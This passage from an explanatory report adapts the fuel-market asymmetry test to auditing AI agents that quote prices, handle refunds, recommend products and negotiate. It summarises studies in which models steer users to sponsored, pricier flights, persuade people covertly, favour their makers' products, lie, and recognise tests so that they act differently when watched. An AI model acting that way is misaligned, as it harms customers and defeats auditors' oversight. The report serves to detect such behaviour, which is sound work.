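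A provider that counts every token correctly can also raise the bill by making the model's answers longer. No published figure gives the right length for an answer, so the auditor again needs a neutral comparison, as in the fuel market.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, test whether a provider is stretching its answers by asking each question twice in separate requests, once as usual and once with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. The instruction normally makes the answer much longer, but it has less effect if the provider is already stretching its answers. Each of 20 questions scores 2 points if the second answer is no longer than the first, 1 point if it is up to 60% longer, and none otherwise. The auditor adds the three highest scores and flags the service if they total at least 3.

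On four open models, the audit caught an average of 85% of simulated providers, each of which stretched between 0% and 100% of its answers. The false alarm rate averaged less than 2% but reached 7.3% for one model given the ordinary instruction "You are a helpful assistant." Chen and colleagues then tested 15 commercial services that offered OpenAI's models and flagged seven. They stress that this doesn't prove deliberate manipulation, because they didn't know how the services were set up.

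A more innocent explanation is that the newer models may respond less to requests for longer answers than the open models used to set the threshold. All seven flagged services advertised GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, while the four services that advertised the older GPT-4o mini scored zero. Six of the seven flagged services scored exactly 3, which takes only two unusual questions out of 20. A customer could test this explanation by putting the same pairs of questions to OpenAI's own service. If the added instruction has just as little effect there, the flag probably reflects the model's normal behaviour rather than anything the reseller did.

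## Does the asymmetry test work on an AI system's advice and actions?

The asymmetry test can work on an AI system that quotes prices or pays refunds, because an auditor can say what the neutral amount would be. It works poorly on advice, where people disagree about the right answer. No published study appears to have fitted the error correction model, the regression economists use for fuel prices, to a language model's outputs. Researchers have mostly experimented by changing who benefits from an answer and checking whether the answer changes.

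The table shows what could play each part of the fuel test for three kinds of AI system.

| Part of the fuel test | Agent that quotes delivery prices | Agent that handles refunds | Chatbot that recommends products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The courier's published tariff | The refund that the policy and facts support | The evidence on each product's quality and price |
| Price | The quote | The refund the agent offers | How often the chatbot recommends the product |
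| Rise and fall | The tariff goes up or down by £10 | New evidence adds £10 to the refund due or takes £10 off | A good or bad review of equal weight |
| Lag | Hours until quotes reflect the new tariff | Messages or days until the offer changes | Replies until the recommendation changes |
| Long-run relation | Tariff plus the usual markup | The offer equals the refund due | No agreed relation |

For refunds, the suspicious pattern is the reverse of rockets and feathers: offers rise slowly and fall quickly. Suppose a customer's photo raises the refund due from £20 to £30, and the agent takes three messages to raise its offer. The courier's photo then shows less damage, and the agent immediately cuts the offer back to £20. Customers who give up after two messages miss the increase, though a cut would still reach them.

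The asymmetry test is harder to apply to a negotiating agent. The closest thing to a cost is the lowest price the seller would accept or the highest price the buyer would pay, and each side usually hides its own figure. Researchers can set both figures in an experiment, but an outsider watching real negotiations has to guess them.

### Where the match breaks

Nobody can say exactly how far a recommendation should move after one bad review, or whether a vague policy entitles a customer to a refund. *DRIP-R* (2026), a set of test cases for retail agents, uses store policies too ambiguous to have a single right outcome. In all four models tested, agents with a "very helpful" persona denied requests significantly less often than agents with a "direct" one. An auditor who treated one reading of such a policy as correct could mistake the effect of a persona for exploitation.

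Answers also depend on who asks. Every driver at a petrol station sees the same price, but a chatbot can infer a user's income from the conversation and adjust its answer. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations, notes that even repeating the same request can return different products. An auditor therefore needs to ask each question many times, posing as several kinds of user.

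A provider can change a model without changing its name, which creates a structural break in the results. If an auditor tests tariff increases on Monday and tariff cuts on Friday, an update on Wednesday could produce a false asymmetry. The auditor can avoid this by sending both kinds of request in random order over the same period.

A language model that handles each request separately has no lag to measure. In the error correction model, today's price depends partly on yesterday's, but this kind of system has no earlier answer to adjust. Its responses can differ by direction in strength but not in speed. An agent that remembers a conversation or looks up its past decisions can respond with a delay.

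Past decisions can strongly influence how a model decides similar requests. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a policy, a borderline refund or claim request, and three similar past cases. They then changed only the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve". Across 65 requests under nine paraphrased public policies, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 42 percentage points. For one request about a disputed computer game, approvals rose from none of six tries to all six. The effect was much smaller when the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy. An early mistaken approval or denial could therefore spread to similar requests.

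### The closest experiment to an asymmetry test

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models revise an estimate equally in both directions. Each model played an auditor and estimated a client's balance, such as the amount to set aside for unpaid bills. A colleague, an outside reviewer or the client's finance chief then said, without new evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low. Some of the twelve model settings revised only towards the more conservative figure, which for unpaid bills normally means a larger one. Others revised in both directions.

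This design has a simpler benchmark than a fuel test. A client's objection should not change the estimate unless it adds new evidence, so the auditor doesn't have to work out how large the right response is. One-way revisions can add up. If an estimate of $1.9 million rises by $100,000 after each objection that it is too low, and stays the same after each objection that it is too high, five objections of each kind leave it $500,000 higher. Caution is normal in accounting, so this pattern alone isn't exploitation, but a refund agent that changed its decisions only when the company objected would worry an auditor.

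Wang measured single revisions, not a path over time. An auditor who can query a quoting agent could measure that path by making 1,000 copies of the same conversation, raising the tariff by £10 in half of them and cutting it by £10 in the other half, and then comparing the average quotes after each reply. All the copies start from the same point, so simple averages would replace most of the regression. The error correction model would still be useful for records of real quotes, where the auditor can't choose when the tariff changes.

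### What do 240 errors out of 400 prove?

Suppose an auditor finds 400 errors in a refund agent's log. The company kept money it owed in 240 of them and paid money it did not owe in the other 160. If errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the number favouring the company would average 200, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. The actual count is four standard deviations from that average, and chance would produce a gap that large in about one log in 16,000.

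Yet the agent may still make both kinds of error equally often. Suppose it makes 80 of each every week. Underpayments last three weeks because customers have to notice them and complain, while the finance team finds and reverses overpayments within two weeks. A snapshot of the log on any day then contains 3 × 80 = 240 errors that favour the company and 2 × 80 = 160 that favour customers, a 60 to 40 split that occurs without any optimization for it.

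Customers still lose something, because the company holds their money for longer than they hold the company's. If each error is worth £10, the company is £800 ahead at any moment. The complaints process causes this asymmetry in outcomes, not the agent's decisions. The auditor can find this out by counting errors by the week they arose, which would give 960 of each kind over 12 weeks.

Other innocent mechanisms can produce the same numbers:

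| Mechanism | How it gives 240 and 160 | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Customers report underpayments more often than overpayments | The agent makes 500 errors of each kind, but the log captures 48% of underpayments and 32% of overpayments | Review a random sample of all decisions |
| More requests are valid than invalid | The agent wrongly decides 5% of 4,800 valid requests and 5% of 3,200 invalid ones | Compare error rates instead of error counts |
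| Errors copy one another | Errors come in 40 groups of ten, and 24 groups favour the company | Treat each group as one observation |

In the last case, 24 groups out of 40 is only 1.3 standard deviations from an even split. Yao and colleagues' results make such groups plausible for any agent that looks up its own past decisions.

Automated checks may not fill the gaps in a log. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that language models used as judges miss whole classes of defects in the work of live transaction agents. Human reviewers can also mislead an auditor if they choose which cases to check. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that a simple average over selectively reviewed cases can stay biased even with unlimited reviews. To correct for this, the auditor should give more weight to cases that reviewers were less likely to check. If staff check a random one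 in ten refunds under £100 and all larger refunds, each error they find among the smaller refunds should count as ten.

The auditor also has to add up the money. If the 240 errors cost customers £2 each and the 160 gave them £5 each, customers gained £320 overall.

### Mirrored prompts

With query access, an auditor can avoid most of these problems by using mirrored prompts, which are pairs of requests that differ only in who benefits. Suppose an invoice contains a £20 mistake that favours the company in one prompt and the customer in the other. The auditor sends each prompt 500 times. The agent corrects the mistake 70% of the time when it favours the company and 90% of the time when it favours the customer.

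The 20-point difference is about eight times its standard error. Neither slow complaints nor the mix of valid and invalid requests can explain it, because the auditor wrote the requests and recorded every answer. But 500 copies of one invoice show only how the agent handles that invoice, so a real audit needs many different pairs.

Small differences take a lot of queries to detect. If the agent corrects about half of all mistakes, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference at the 5% significance level needs about 400 queries of each kind. A 5-point difference takes about 1,600 of each.

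A consistent difference is strong evidence that the agent's answer depends on who benefits, but it doesn't show why. The cause could be the company's instructions, the model's training or a written policy. An auditor who can edit the instructions can test the first explanation by removing a sentence about protecting revenue and checking whether the difference shrinks.

### Sponsored and self-favouring recommendations

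Mirrored prompts are harder to write for recommendations, because swapping two brand names also swaps everything the model has learned about them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* by choosing the sponsors at random in each trial. They asked 23 models to act as assistants for a flight-booking company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. Each model could recommend a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one at about half the price.

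Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of users who seemed poor, so an auditor who tested only one kind of user would have got a misleading rate.

Because sponsors were chosen at random, a preference for particular airlines can't explain the result. However, the sponsored flight was always the expensive one, so the experiment didn't test the reverse case. Adding trials in which the cheap flight was sponsored, or neither was, would show how much of each rate came from sponsorship.

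In a second experiment, the user asked to book an unsponsored flight, and Wu and colleagues checked whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and described it more favourably. Because they had shuffled the sponsors, an impartial assistant should have described the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 95% of the replies that mentioned it.

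In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. An inability to compare the flights therefore does not explain the original recommendations.

The replication also showed how easily a measured rate can be wrong. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the model that classified the answers often ran out of space before it gave a classification, so the sponsored rate appeared to be 4.7%. They had expected about 65% based on the original study. The corrected rate for GPT-4o was 45%, while the original estimates implied about 71%. Maier and colleagues think the most likely reason for this difference is that OpenAI had changed the model it offered under that name.

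In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people act on such recommendations by asking 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They measured detection by asking participants which books the system had promoted, and gave a score of zero to anyone who noticed no promotion.

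| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Higher places in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First places in a chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion by a chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion that the chatbot tried to hide | 40.7% | 9.5% |

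The random assignment shows that persuasion changed people's choices, but there is little evidence that it left them worse off. Sponsored books were no worse on average, and participants in every condition were about equally willing to keep their book rather than take a $1 bonus. After participants learned about the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions. Most people who had been steered did not detect it, so auditors who rely on complaints could miss this kind of steering.

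Models may also favour the companies that made them. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank their makers' products against competitors'. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than performance benchmarks justified, or one extra place in every five rankings. This difference is small, and it is a bias only if the benchmarks measure what users need.

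A mirrored design can test for bias without measuring quality. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models either their true identity or a false one, then tested how strongly the models associated particular companies and chief executives with good or bad words. If a model's preference follows the identity it was given, real differences between the companies can't be the reason.

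### Buyer and seller agents

Negotiations are easier to mirror because two models can swap roles. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer and seller bargained over a supply contract and divided the profit it created. When both sides used models from the same provider, the buyer got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the providers' best models faced each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

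These results don't mean that OpenAI's models are unfair to buyers or that Qwen is unfair to sellers. In bargaining theory, the more patient side gets more, so an even split isn't automatically neutral. Liang and Xu therefore used a theoretical equilibrium as their benchmark. The level of patience set in each agent's instructions explained 90% of the variation in the split that the study's design produced. An auditor who compared two companies' agents without seeing those instructions could blame the model for a setting that the company chose.

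The rules of the experiment can also favour one side. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that nearly every model got a better deal as the seller than as the buyer, but it could not establish whether this came from the models or from the way the test set each side's price limits. An auditor could check this by running the same test with simple programs that bargain identically in both roles. If the sellers still did better, the test itself would favour sellers.

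Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that people may not notice when their AI agent gets them a worse price. In the experiment, 69 employees had AI agents buy and sell personal belongings for them in four parallel versions of the same market. In two versions, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the mean price was about $20. Yet on a fairness scale from 1 to 7, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06.

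Haiku's users lost money because their agent bargained less well, not because anyone set out to exploit them. Both this experiment and Liang and Xu's measured how the two sides split the gains, which is closer to measuring a high margin than an asymmetric response. To test for asymmetry, researchers could raise or lower the seller's cost by $10 halfway through a negotiation and compare how far the agreed price moves in each case.

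### The cost of limited access

Auditors who see only yes-or-no decisions can still detect unequal treatment, but they may need many more queries. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, audited small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The auditor had to decide whether the share of positive predictions differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points. As in the betting test for token bills, the auditor checked the evidence after each answer and could stop early. The table gives the average number of queries before each audit ended:

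| Actual gap | Decisions only | Probabilities | Logits (raw scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

The same approach could compare the two halves of mirrored prompts. The savings are less clear-cut than they look because the richer audits compared average scores instead of decisions. Logits also didn't always help. Among people who actually earned more than $50,000, one model had a gap of 2 points, well within the limit. Audits based on decisions or probabilities usually passed the model, but audits based on logits often ended without a verdict.

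Cases near the limit were hard to decide with any kind of output. When the gap among those high earners was 7.5 points, 80% of the decision-only audits reached no verdict. The stopping rules are also approximate, so they don't guarantee a cap on false alarms as the betting test does.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) examined whether more queries or computing power could make up for limited access to the audited model. They trained neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied the size of each network, the number of queries and how much of the model the network had access to.

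Queries and computing power mattered most for estimating a gap between two groups. With a reasonably large auditing network, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is encouraging for mirrored prompts, which also measure a gap between two averages. But the audited models were small classifiers trained on artificial data, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial refund agent.

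The auditors' level of access mattered much more when a developer could tamper with the evidence. In the second audit, the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final decision did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries they made. Access to the model's raw scores and internal layers improved detection.

The third audit looked for lies by four open language models, using a score on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the model's internal layers averaged 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, they averaged 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer they reached 0.98. Extra data made up for most, but not all, of the missing access. On kinds of lie that the auditing networks had not trained on, the average was 0.67, even with full access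 and the most data. A detector trained on one form of deception may therefore miss a refund agent that misleads customers in another way.

### Models that recognize a test

Goyal and colleagues note that models are becoming "eval-aware", meaning they can detect when someone is evaluating them. A model may then behave differently than it does with ordinary users, even if the company has not tampered with anything. It is unclear how much this affects refunds or recommendations.

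Mirrored prompts can fail because hundreds of tidy, nearly identical disputes look like a test. If the agent recognizes the test and treats both sides equally, every pair will look fair, however many the auditor sends. An auditor can make the test harder to recognize by starting from real customers' requests, changing one detail in each, and spreading them out over time. The auditor should also use the same channel as customers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* recommends auditing shopping advice through chatbots' web interfaces, because earlier research found that answers differed through the API.

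As with platform prices, the auditor can also check whether the agent treats test accounts like ordinary customers, by resubmitting copies of requests that the agent has already decided. The auditor should submit the copies within a few days, because a model update could also change the decisions.
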